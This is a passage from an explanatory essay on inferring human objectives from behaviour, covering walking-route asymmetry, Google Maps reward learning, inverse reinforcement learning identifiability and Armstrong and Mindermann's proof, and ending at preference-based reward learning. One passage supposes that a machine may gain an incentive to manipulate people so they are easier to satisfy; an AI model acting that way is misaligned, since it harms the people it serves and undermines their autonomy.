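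To test this, Bongiorno and colleagues took pairs of points 200 to 250 metres apart with at least 50 recorded walks between them, including at least 20 in each direction. They compared how often people used each route in each direction. At the 5% significance level, they rejected symmetry for 32% of the pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco, where chance alone would give about 5%. One person could have settled on two different routes by accident and kept to them, so the researchers also pooled the walks of different people and still found the asymmetry.

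Their alternative is that people try to keep heading towards the destination. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between street $i$ and the straight line to the destination, the cost of a route is

$$\sum_i |\theta_i|\, l_i,$$

again with a random error for each street. In one of their examples, the shortest route was 935 metres long, but the person took one of 938 metres. The angle cost was 400 metre-radians for the route the person took and 516 for the shorter one, so the two routes are nearly tied on distance but far apart on direction.

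A small grid shows how this cost leads to different routes out and back. Suppose the destination is three blocks east and four blocks north, and each block is 100 metres long. There are 35 routes with no detour, all 700 metres long. On the route that starts with the three eastward blocks, the walker is 53°, 63° and 76° off course in turn, and then walks the last four blocks straight towards the destination. In radians, the cost is

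$$100 \times (0.927 + 1.107 + 1.326) = 336.$$

Of the 35 routes, the one that starts with the three eastward blocks has the lowest cost, while starting with the four northward blocks has a cost of 366. Retracing the lowest-cost route home would mean starting with the four southward blocks, at a cost of 366, but starting with the three westward blocks has a cost of only 336. Someone who minimises this cost therefore walks out along two sides of the rectangle and home along the other two.

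Bongiorno and colleagues ran each model 1,000 times for every walk and counted how often it produced exactly the route the person took. When the start and end of the walk were 150 metres apart, the angle model did better for 68% of walks. At 1 km, this fell to 53%, close to a tie. They suggest that people mostly go by direction on short walks because it takes little thought, and pay more attention to distance when a detour would take more effort. The comparison only shows which of the two models is better, so both could still be poor.

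Other factors could produce asymmetry. Walking uphill is harder than walking downhill, and someone who walks out in daylight may prefer better-lit streets when returning after dark. Bongiorno and colleagues did not include gradient or time of day in their models. But San Francisco is the hillier of the two cities and showed less asymmetry, so hills are probably not the main cause.

The Psychonomic Society's *Stepping right when your next destination is straight ahead* lists other rules suggested by laboratory studies, including few turns, a long first stretch and little deviation from a straight line. Bongiorno and colleagues checked the preference for a long first stretch and found that people's first stretches were shorter than those on the shortest routes. Fewer turns may matter more. For *User Preferences and the Shortest Path* (2021), researchers added eleven factors one at a time to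 a route-finding program and compared its routes with those of students at the University of Regensburg. Penalising turns brought the program's routes closer to the students' than almost any other factor did. But a route has the same number of turns in both directions, so a dislike of turning can't explain the asymmetry either.

### What Google Maps learned from drivers

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer drivers' preferences from the routes they took. They trained a reward function on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million others from different dates. The function scores every stretch of road using features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

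The method requires an assumption about how drivers choose routes. The version that worked best assumes that drivers weigh all the alternatives for the next ten stretches of road and expect to take the best route after that. It was about a quarter of a percentage point more accurate than a version that assumes drivers weigh every possible route to the destination, and training was 70% faster.

The worldwide results for driving were:

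| How the program picks a route | Exactly matches the driver's route | Average overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Quickest route, with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The researchers describe the relative gain from 42.8% to 49.6% as a 15.9% improvement. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in some regions, the gain was 24.1%. Just over half of the predicted driving routes still differed at some point from the route the driver took. No single reward could match every driver's route, because two people making the same trip at the same time may go different ways, and the program would give both the same route. The researchers suggested personal rewards as a next step. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework* takes a similar step by estimating travel times separately for each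 driver.

In tests in nine metropolitan areas, the hand-set penalties matched 42.7% of driving routes. A neural network that scored roads by their general features raised this to 46.3%. Adding a separate adjustable number for every stretch of road, 360 million of them in the worldwide version, raised it to 50.3%. More than half of the program's improvement therefore came from learning which particular roads people use or avoid, without learning their reasons.

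Some of those numbers compensated for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road. The program learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which improved its routes by offsetting the map's error. A learned reward can therefore reflect errors in the map as well as what people want.

The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Many of these people may have been following Google's suggestions, so the new reward may partly reproduce the old one. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the new reward will not reflect what users really prefer.

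### The reasons people give

Since behaviour doesn't settle what people want from a route, a researcher might ask them. Golledge (1995), in *Defining the Criteria Used in Path Selection*, had 32 adults, most of them students, choose routes on simple maps. They then rated how much each of ten criteria had mattered in those choices, and how much each mattered in their everyday travel. Shortest distance had the highest average rating both times, 4.2 on the maps and 4.4 in everyday travel. But least time fell from 4.1 on the maps to 2.6 in everyday travel, while taking the first route they noticed rose from 2.5 to 4.3, so by their own account everyday travel depends heavily on habit.

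People's route choices differed somewhat from their ratings. In the first task, all three routes were the same length, so distance gave people no reason to choose one over another. On a plain grid, 67% of people chose a route with the fewest turns, a criterion they had rated below distance and time, and 47% started with the longest leg, a criterion with an average rating of only 2.3. But a route with one turn has to start with either its longer or its shorter leg, so many people would start with the longer one even if nobody cared which came first.

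Turning the map round probably made almost no difference to the share of people choosing the fewest turns on Golledge's grid. He reported that the share fell from 65% to 7%, which would be strong evidence that people have no fixed criterion, but the 7% is probably a misprint. He gives an average of 67% for the grid, which fits the 65% only if the other figure is about 69%. As in Boston and San Francisco, people often returned by a different route, except when the trip included a stop along the way.

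Drivers' answers can also depend on how researchers ask. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) describes a web survey in which drivers most often considered whether a route was the fastest. When asked in the same survey to pick a route home from work on a prototype navigation screen, 49.1% picked the fuel-efficient one. The screen may have made them think about fuel, or they may have been willing to give up a minute or two to save it.

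In *HappyRouting* (2024), people drove both the fastest route and a slower one that a program had chosen to make them feel better. They felt better on the slower route and preferred it overall, but most said they would use it only when they weren't pressed for time. A single list of priorities would therefore misdescribe them unless it accounted for how rushed they were.

### Whether people want a car that drives like them

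Engineers who want a self-driving car to suit its owner have often tried to copy the owner's driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 15 students drove a simulator and later came back to ride as passengers. On each of four driving tasks, they experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another student's style and their own, without knowing which was which. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving from quirks of the simulator.

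On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. But on each task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. On each task, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. One participant said their own lane change "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

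People may think they drive more carefully than they do, and want a car that drives the way they think they drive. Or they may enjoy a ride and then assume it resembles their own driving, in which case an engineer learns nothing new from their idea of their own style. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It was also small, its simulator didn't move, and it offered only four styles, so the style people liked best may not have been among them. Participants did know something about their own driving, since they were wrong less often than the 75% expected from guessing at random among four styles.

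Later studies support part of the result. According to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021), researchers at Florida Atlantic University surveyed 352 people about their driving and found that most wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but less aggressively. The survey can't show whether people described their own driving accurately. In another simulator study, *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues report that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much the person trusts the car. Basu and colleagues also found that preferences varied between tasks.

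### Corrections people don't notice

Driving involves many small adjustments, and people can be unaware of what their own hands are doing. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the line by 2 to 10 degrees, and people moved their hands the other way to make it look straight. When the researchers asked which way their hands had gone, people grossly underestimated how far their hands had veered from straight ahead. They did no better when they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed.

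Larger changes can also go unnoticed. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people tracking a target did not report a difference between a 20-degree rotation and no rotation, although the rotation changed their movements. They did notice a 60-degree rotation.

Some information about these corrections may still reach conscious judgement. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (Pereira, Skiba and colleagues, 2021), 31 people steered a cursor to a target with a joystick. On 79% of trials, the computer rotated the cursor's path by about 20 degrees. People corrected for the rotation every time but reported it only 67% of the time. They also rated their confidence in each answer. When they said that nothing had been wrong, they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed. By a statistical measure, their confidence was almost as accurate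 as the information behind each answer allowed, whether or not they had noticed the rotation.

So a yes-or-no question can miss information that a confidence rating picks up. But all of these people knew they were trying to draw a straight line or hit a target, even though they couldn't fully report how they did it. The experiments therefore give a reason to distrust people's accounts of how they move, but not their accounts of what they want.

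### Hidden objectives, rules of thumb and preferences made up on the spot

People may have a stable objective for routes that they can't describe. The angle cost did better than distance in two cities with very different street plans, and Google's reward predicted trips from dates it hadn't trained on. Both results suggest something regular in people's choices, and the hand experiments show that people can pursue a goal accurately without knowing how they do it. But a stable objective should also work in new places, and Google's rewards were less accurate in other regions. The drop could reflect differences in local roads as well as in what drivers want.

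People may choose routes by rules of thumb rather than by optimising an overall objective. *Local Optimization Strategies in Urban Vehicular Mobility* (2015) describes a simple model in which drivers minimise travel time one step at a time, without planning the whole trip. The model reproduces most of the overall statistics for how long trips of different distances take. Many ways of choosing could produce the same statistics, so this is weak evidence about how individual drivers choose.

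On the grid, a rule of thumb can be close to an objective. Suppose that at each corner a walker takes the street that points most nearly at the destination. This walker starts north and then zigzags, for a total of 405 metre-radians, while somebody minimising the total would go round the edge for 336. Both care about direction, but only the second optimises the whole path. Bongiorno and colleagues tested the version that minimises the total, so their results don't show whether the corner rule would have predicted people's routes better. If the effort of planning also counts, the corner rule might even be the best overall choice for somebody who would rather zigzag than plan.

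The remaining possibility is that people form a preference only when they have to choose or when somebody asks. Their priorities changed between the map task and everyday travel, between relaxed trips and rushed ones, and between driving tasks in a simulator, but someone with a fixed rule, such as taking the pleasant road unless they are late, would also choose differently in different circumstances. Stronger evidence would be people changing their answer when nothing relevant had changed. Golledge tested this by turning the map. If the 7% is a misprint, people on the plain grid chose in much the same way whichever way up the map was. The best evidence that people form preferences on the spot is the survey in which drivers said they considered speed and then chose to save fuel, but that also fits a stable willingness to trade a little time for fuel.

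An experiment like Selinger's exoskeleton study would help separate these explanations. Researchers could add a few minutes to someone's usual route, let the person try the alternatives, and see whether they switch. A person with a stable objective should move to whichever route now scores best and return when the delay ends. Someone who relies on habit might keep the usual route, and so might someone who steers by direction, since the delay doesn't change which way the streets point.

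## Inferring the objective from observed behaviour

If someone regularly takes a longer route home, they may prefer it, be wrong about the shorter one, or be used to it. Recording more of their walks makes the next one easier to predict, but may never show which explanation is right. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out which kinds of ambiguity an observer can resolve by watching people in new surroundings, and have proved that one kind remains however much the observer watches.

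### A reward of zero fits everything

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describes every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and let $a_1$ stand for whatever the person does in each state. Let $P_a$ be a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $V$ list how much reward, discounted over time, the person can expect from each state if they carry on as they are. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state,

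$$P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V \quad \text{for every alternative action } a.$$

The person's action leads, on average, to places at least as valuable as those any other available action would lead to. The values follow from the reward through $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, so this condition is a list of linear inequalities on $R$.

Any behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant, because every course of action then has the same value. To settle on one reward, Ng and Russell chose, from those that fit the observed behaviour, the one that puts the person's policy furthest ahead of the alternatives. This rule gives a single answer, but the observed behaviour doesn't support that reward over the others that fit.

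### Turning costs into odds

People don't do the same thing every time, so a model in which they always take the best path can't fit them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the formula that Mehrdad and colleagues later applied to reaching, $P(\tau) = e^{-C(\tau)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Among all the formulas that reproduce the average features of the recorded paths, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, this one assumes the least about everything else. Setting every cost to zero no longer fits all possible behaviour, because it would make all paths equally likely.

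Suppose someone can walk home by a street in 10 minutes or through a park in 12. Each minute of walking lowers a route's value to them by 1, and the park raises it by $b$. In the model, the odds that they take the park are $e^{b-2}$ to 1, so a person with no feelings about the park would take it on about 12% of days. If they take it on nine days out of ten, then $e^{b-2} = 9$ and $b = 2 + \ln 9$, so their inferred liking for the park is worth about 4.2 minutes of walking. The result would be the same if they usually believed that the street was closed, or went through the park out of habit.

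A program can imitate people well with the wrong reward, so the error may not matter for prediction. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the trips of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for the quickest route. The researchers also note that if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a program that matches the drivers' average features performs as well as the drivers do, whatever the true weights.

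The randomness in the formula can also be interpreted in different ways. Many researchers treat it as error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists get the same probabilities for a person who never errs, by supposing that each option has a temporary appeal that the person knows about and the observer can't see. The walker who took the street on the tenth day may have done so by mistake or may have been late for dinner. A helper should correct a mistake but not a sensible response to being late.

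The predicted share of trips on each route also depends on where the randomness enters. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. Under the formula for whole paths, each route gets a third of the trips. If people instead make a noisy choice at every junction, half of them take the separate route and a quarter take each of the others. On the way back, each route gets a third, because all three part at B. Noisy choices at junctions could therefore produce some of the difference between outward and return walks in Boston and San Francisco, even among people who care only about distance.

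### What a second environment can settle

The estimate that the walker's preference for the park is equivalent to 4.2 minutes also depends on how noisy their choices are. If they respond twice as strongly to each minute, choosing the park on nine days out of ten implies a preference equivalent to only 3.1 minutes. More data from this walk cannot distinguish between the two estimates, but data from another walk can. If the park adds five minutes to that walk instead of two, the first estimate predicts that they will choose it on 31% of days, and the second predicts 2%.

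Another ambiguity lies between valuing a place and valuing what it leads to. Someone who crosses the park to reach a café may like the park, the café or both. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how far this ambiguity extends for people who trade off reward against a taste for varied behaviour. Even if an observer knows such a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, it fits every reward of the form

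$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the taste for variety, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$, and $v$ is any function of the state. The function $v$ represents how much the person values being in a state, including everything that may follow. With four states and three actions, a reward consists of 12 numbers. The policy supplies only eight independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves four of the reward's numbers free.

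Cao and colleagues proved that observing the person in a second environment can determine those four numbers, except for an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The person must have the same reward in both environments, and the environments must differ enough in their dynamics or in how heavily the person discounts the future. For example, if the café moves across town and the person still goes to the park, the park must be worth something in itself. If the two environments are too alike, small errors in estimating the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

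Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three planner models that researchers use most. In the first, people always choose the best action; in the second, they are more likely to choose actions with higher value; and the third uses the trade-off that Cao and colleagues assumed. For all three, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if a machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but nobody can guarantee good results in a new one. This is a serious limit, because a machine that stays in the old environment could often copy the person instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns against treating a learned reward as a measure of people's welfare without further assumptions or evidence.

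### Three explanations of one walk

Those results assume that the observer already knows how the person's wants turn into behaviour. Without that knowledge, the walk through the park fits at least three explanations, and each calls for different help.

| Why the walker takes the park | Useful help | What they do on hearing that the street is open |
|---|---|---|
| They like it | Keep the route, and look for greenery on other trips | Keep taking the park |
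| They wrongly think the street is closed | Tell them it is open | Switch to the street |
| Habit | Offer the street, in case they want the two minutes | Probably keep taking the park |

Now suppose the walker hurts an ankle and a driverless cart has to take them home, and the street is still two minutes faster. If they like the park as much as the model implies, taking the street saves 2 minutes but loses something worth 4.2 minutes to them. If they were mistaken or acting from habit, it saves 2 minutes and loses nothing. The cart should take the street if the chance that they like the park is below about 48%. But the explanations can predict the walks equally well, and in that case, by Bayes's rule, even a hundred walks don't change their relative odds.

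Telling the walker that the street is open is a better test than watching another hundred walks. If they switch routes, they probably believed it was closed. But this assumes there are only three possible explanations, and a walker who prefers the park might switch to be polite. Habit is also hard to interpret, because one person would be glad to save two minutes while another likes not having to think about the route.

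### Armstrong and Mindermann's proof

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how people plan. They define a planner $p$ as any rule that maps a reward $R$ to a policy. They model a person as a pair $(p, R)$ whose behaviour is $p(R)$. The observer knows the complete policy $\pi$ and has to find the right pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

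The proof first shows that every reward is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$. If $p$ is the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, then $p(R) = \pi$ for every reward $R$, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. A cautious machine also can't find a policy that is acceptable under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, for any policy the machine adopts, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

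Some of the pairs that fit are very simple to construct from the policy:

- A planner that ignores rewards and always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero. This person acts purely from habit and wants nothing.
- A planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with Shah's function as the reward: 1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.
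- A planner that takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else. This person always does what they like least.

The last step applies the same reversal to the true pair. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If a walker likes the park and plans sensibly, their walks fit equally well with a walker who hates the park and plans perversely. Moving the café or closing the street doesn't distinguish the two, because they respond identically to every change. Cao and colleagues resolved a different ambiguity, and they could rule out the perverse walker only because they had assumed a planner that prefers higher rewards.

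### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the truth

Most people would reject the perverse walker as far-fetched. Scientists often reject far-fetched explanations because simpler ones are available, so Armstrong and Mindermann checked whether a preference for simplicity would rule out this one. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can produce the policy with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three artificial pairs need only a few instructions on top of the policy. This puts them close to the minimum, so the true pair can't be much simpler than they are. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward takes only a few more symbols, so favouring the simplest pair also doesn't distinguish what a person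 wants from the opposite.

The true pair is probably much longer, because it has to separate what people want from how they go wrong, and the policy doesn't supply the detail needed to do that. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A true account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

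As an invented example, suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, an artificial pair takes 100 more and the true pair takes 10,000 more. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so the artificial pair would be $2^{9,900}$ times as probable as the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the artificial pairs are close to the minimum length, provided that the programming language can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in little code. They only conjecture that the true pair is much longer, because a proof would require a precise definition of a reasonable account of human wants, which researchers are still looking for. Some readers suggested other measures of simplicity, such as counting running time or requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Counting running time doesn't rule out the habit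 pair, which takes barely longer to run than the policy. Requiring similar complexity excludes the three listed pairs but admits others that treat behaviour as pure habit in some situations and as perfectly rational in the rest.

On their account, the observer needs *normative assumptions*: beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody can derive from observation alone. One example might be that people usually want what they repeatedly pay for. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

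The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a misleading advertisement gets someone to buy a product. The person may now want the product and have chosen sensibly, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertisement has overridden them. Both interpretations fit everything the person does before and after. A machine that assigns even a small probability to the first may have an incentive to change people so that they are easier to satisfy.

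Looking inside a person might help identify their objective. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and judge Bob's cards by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge his cards by his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she was using the odds or Bob's manner. But interpreting the code requires knowing what its variables stand for, and the same difficulty arises with activity in a human brain.

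### When the planner model is wrong

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this simplified task wide open.

Christiano argues that making a model of behaviour more accurate eventually produces a perfect mimic, which repeats the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, so he calls the error model "the main affair". But people aren't simply rational planners who make random errors, and he sees no reason why fully describing their errors should be easier than fully describing their behaviour. Ordinary training can't supply the error model,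 because predicting behaviour accurately doesn't show which decisions to discard. He accepts that a simple error model can work for driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans show how particular errors in the planner model distort what is inferred about a person's wants. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, the program may infer that they like resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action involves such assumptions. When a pilot under attack hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about what the pilot values.

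They also simulated a woman with nine days to write a paper, who puts it off until the last. Writing costs her 1 unit of effort. A rational person who valued the finished paper at more than 1 would write it on the first day, so a standard program became very confident after six days that she didn't care about it. But people tend to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose that she divides anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$, and that the paper brings her 2.2 units the day after she writes it. Writing today is worth

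$$-1 + \frac{2.2}{2} = 0.10,$$

while writing tomorrow looks better from today:

$$-\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2.2}{3} = 0.23.$$

She therefore puts off the paper until the last day, although it is worth more than twice the effort. When Steinhardt and Evans let the program explain her behaviour this way, it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

A model can predict someone's behaviour well and still get their goal wrong. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal but gets two days wrong will score lower. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the way somebody works may reveal the goal, for instance if a student keeps returning to topics that will be in an exam. But the data must cover enough of the person's life to show this, and most online records cover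 only short stretches.

The damage a slightly wrong model does depends on where the error is. Skalse and Abate proved that even a mild error about how much people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that a reward close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour, as it might if they were slightly mistaken about the task. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The two results are compatible because a small mistake about discounting can mean that the reward that best explains the behaviour is far from the true one, in which case the second result doesn't apply. The second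 result also doesn't cover people who always make the same choice in the same state.

### The circle between intention and utility

A formal definition of intention might seem to help, because an observer could use it to check which outcomes a person intended. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes one. Roughly, a person intends to affect an outcome by an action if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some alternative action would have been at least as good.

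The walker who values the park at 4.2 minutes scores $-12 + 4.2 = -7.8$ by going through it and −10 by taking the street. If they could enjoy the park either way, the street would score −5.8 and become the better choice, so under the definition they intended to visit the park. Another walker doesn't care about the park but believes that the street is blocked and that trying it would mean a 25-minute journey. Guaranteeing this walker a visit to the park leaves the street at −25, still worse than −12, so they didn't intend to visit the park. The definition gives sensible answers for both walkers, but only because it starts with their utilities and beliefs.

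Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) developed a related definition for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and used it to infer intentions from behaviour. Their test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes course. The definition again includes the agent's utility, and the test requires an agent that adapts when circumstances change. A walker who goes through the park out of habit would take the same route even if the outcome were guaranteed.

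Defining what someone intended, then, requires their utility function. Inferring that function from their behaviour requires knowing which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, which in turn requires some view of what they were trying to do. Two equations can often determine two unknowns that depend on each other, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour doesn't supply enough equations, so the rest must come from another source.

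Infants seem to infer goals by assuming that others act efficiently. György Gergely and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. After the researchers removed the barrier, the infants looked longer when the circle repeated its jump than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the unnecessary jump surprised them. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way didn't show this difference.

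An observer who assumes efficiency can infer a goal from a path and its obstacles without first knowing the utility function. This works less well when the obstacle is imaginary, as it is for the walker who wrongly thinks the street is closed. It also infers the wrong goal for the woman who puts off her paper. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which children as young as 18 months seem to allow for some mistakes and will help an adult who is failing at something.

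### Learning people's mistakes along with their goals

Many researchers hope to infer people's biases and goals together from their behaviour. One program inferred both by allowing for a woman's impatience, so it did not conclude that she didn't care about her paper. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of how people plan led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. If this holds generally, research in psychology should make the method steadily more useful, even if nobody ever completes the list of human biases.

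Joint learning works in these cases because researchers supply a short list of possible planners. The list allowed the woman to choose sensibly with some noise or to overweight the present, but not to pursue the opposite of what she wanted. Shah and colleagues tried a less restrictive approach in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from data how behaviour relates to reward. Such training requires examples in which somebody already knows the reward, so the problem becomes which examples to choose.

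An observer can sometimes also recover false beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people for whom gathering information before a choice is costly. In the simplest version of the model, an observer who doesn't know what people believed beforehand can work out this cost and some of their preferences, but only certain features of the rest. Once all the preferences are known, the observer can work out the beliefs too, even false ones. If the walker weighs information as the model assumes, an observer could tell a liking for the park from a mistake about the street by seeing how the walker responds to changes in each.

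If a model of behaviour ignores limits on attention, the inferred reward may have to account for their effects. In a comparison in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a simulated driver with limited attention crosses patches of ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes unlimited attention, so the researchers let it add a bonus for driving over ice and another for ice between traffic cones. Such a reward might fit the driving well, but a car built to maximise it would steer towards ice.

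People also learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods that account for people's uncertainty or errors assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone new to the neighbourhood may walk through the park for a month, then discover the street and switch to it. A program that averages over the whole period would infer a mild liking for the park.

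Researchers can measure part of the planner separately in narrow settings such as human movement, but they have no comparable measurement for how somebody chooses a career. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) infer the costs behind people's movements while taking the body's dynamics and noise as given, since laboratories often have good models of both.

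### Limited planning and shared assumptions

Alanqary and colleagues tried to explain mistakes as the result of limited planning. Their simulated agents look a few steps ahead, carry out a partial plan and then plan again. They can also confuse a goal with a similar one or carry out an action they didn't intend. In one experiment, people watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors that needed single-use keys. In one maze, the agent was heading for the red gem and used a key on the first door before collecting the other keys it needed, so it could no longer reach the gem.

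As soon as the agent opened the first door, people realised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The limited-planning model produced the same inference. The standard noisy model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across all 16 mazes, the limited-planning model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. On mazes where the agent just took a few wrong steps, the limited-planning model did slightly worse than models that allowed only for such slips.

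In another experiment, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When an agent spelled "paer", people understood that it was aiming for "pear". They could infer this because they know how people misspell words, and the researchers built a similar assumption into their model. Both experiments gave observers a short list of possible goals. The results show that a better planner model can match human judgement when the possible goals are known, but they don't explain where such a list would come from in ordinary life.

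The model's agreement with people still suggests that some of the shared assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind are specific enough to write into a program. If people agree on what counts as a mistake, a machine might learn the remaining assumptions from human judgements and use them to rule out the perverse walker.

People agree less in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An observer who relies on human judgement to separate wants from mistakes must therefore decide whose judgement to use and on which occasion.

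## Asking people, or a language model, to judge paths

Many people who can't do a backflip, or write down what makes one good, can still say which of two attempts was better. Researchers can fit an objective to these judgments without anyone demonstrating the task. But they still need a kind of planner model, because they have to assume how a person's wants lead to their answers.

### From choices to scores

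Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this approach work for complex behaviour in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They took one- to two-second clips of a program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. Contractors read a short description of the task, then watched two clips at a time. They picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them.

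If the rewards in the two clips add up to $G_1$ and $G_2$, the method assumes that a person picks the first clip with probability

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}.$$

This is the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for drivers' routes, applied to just two paths. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

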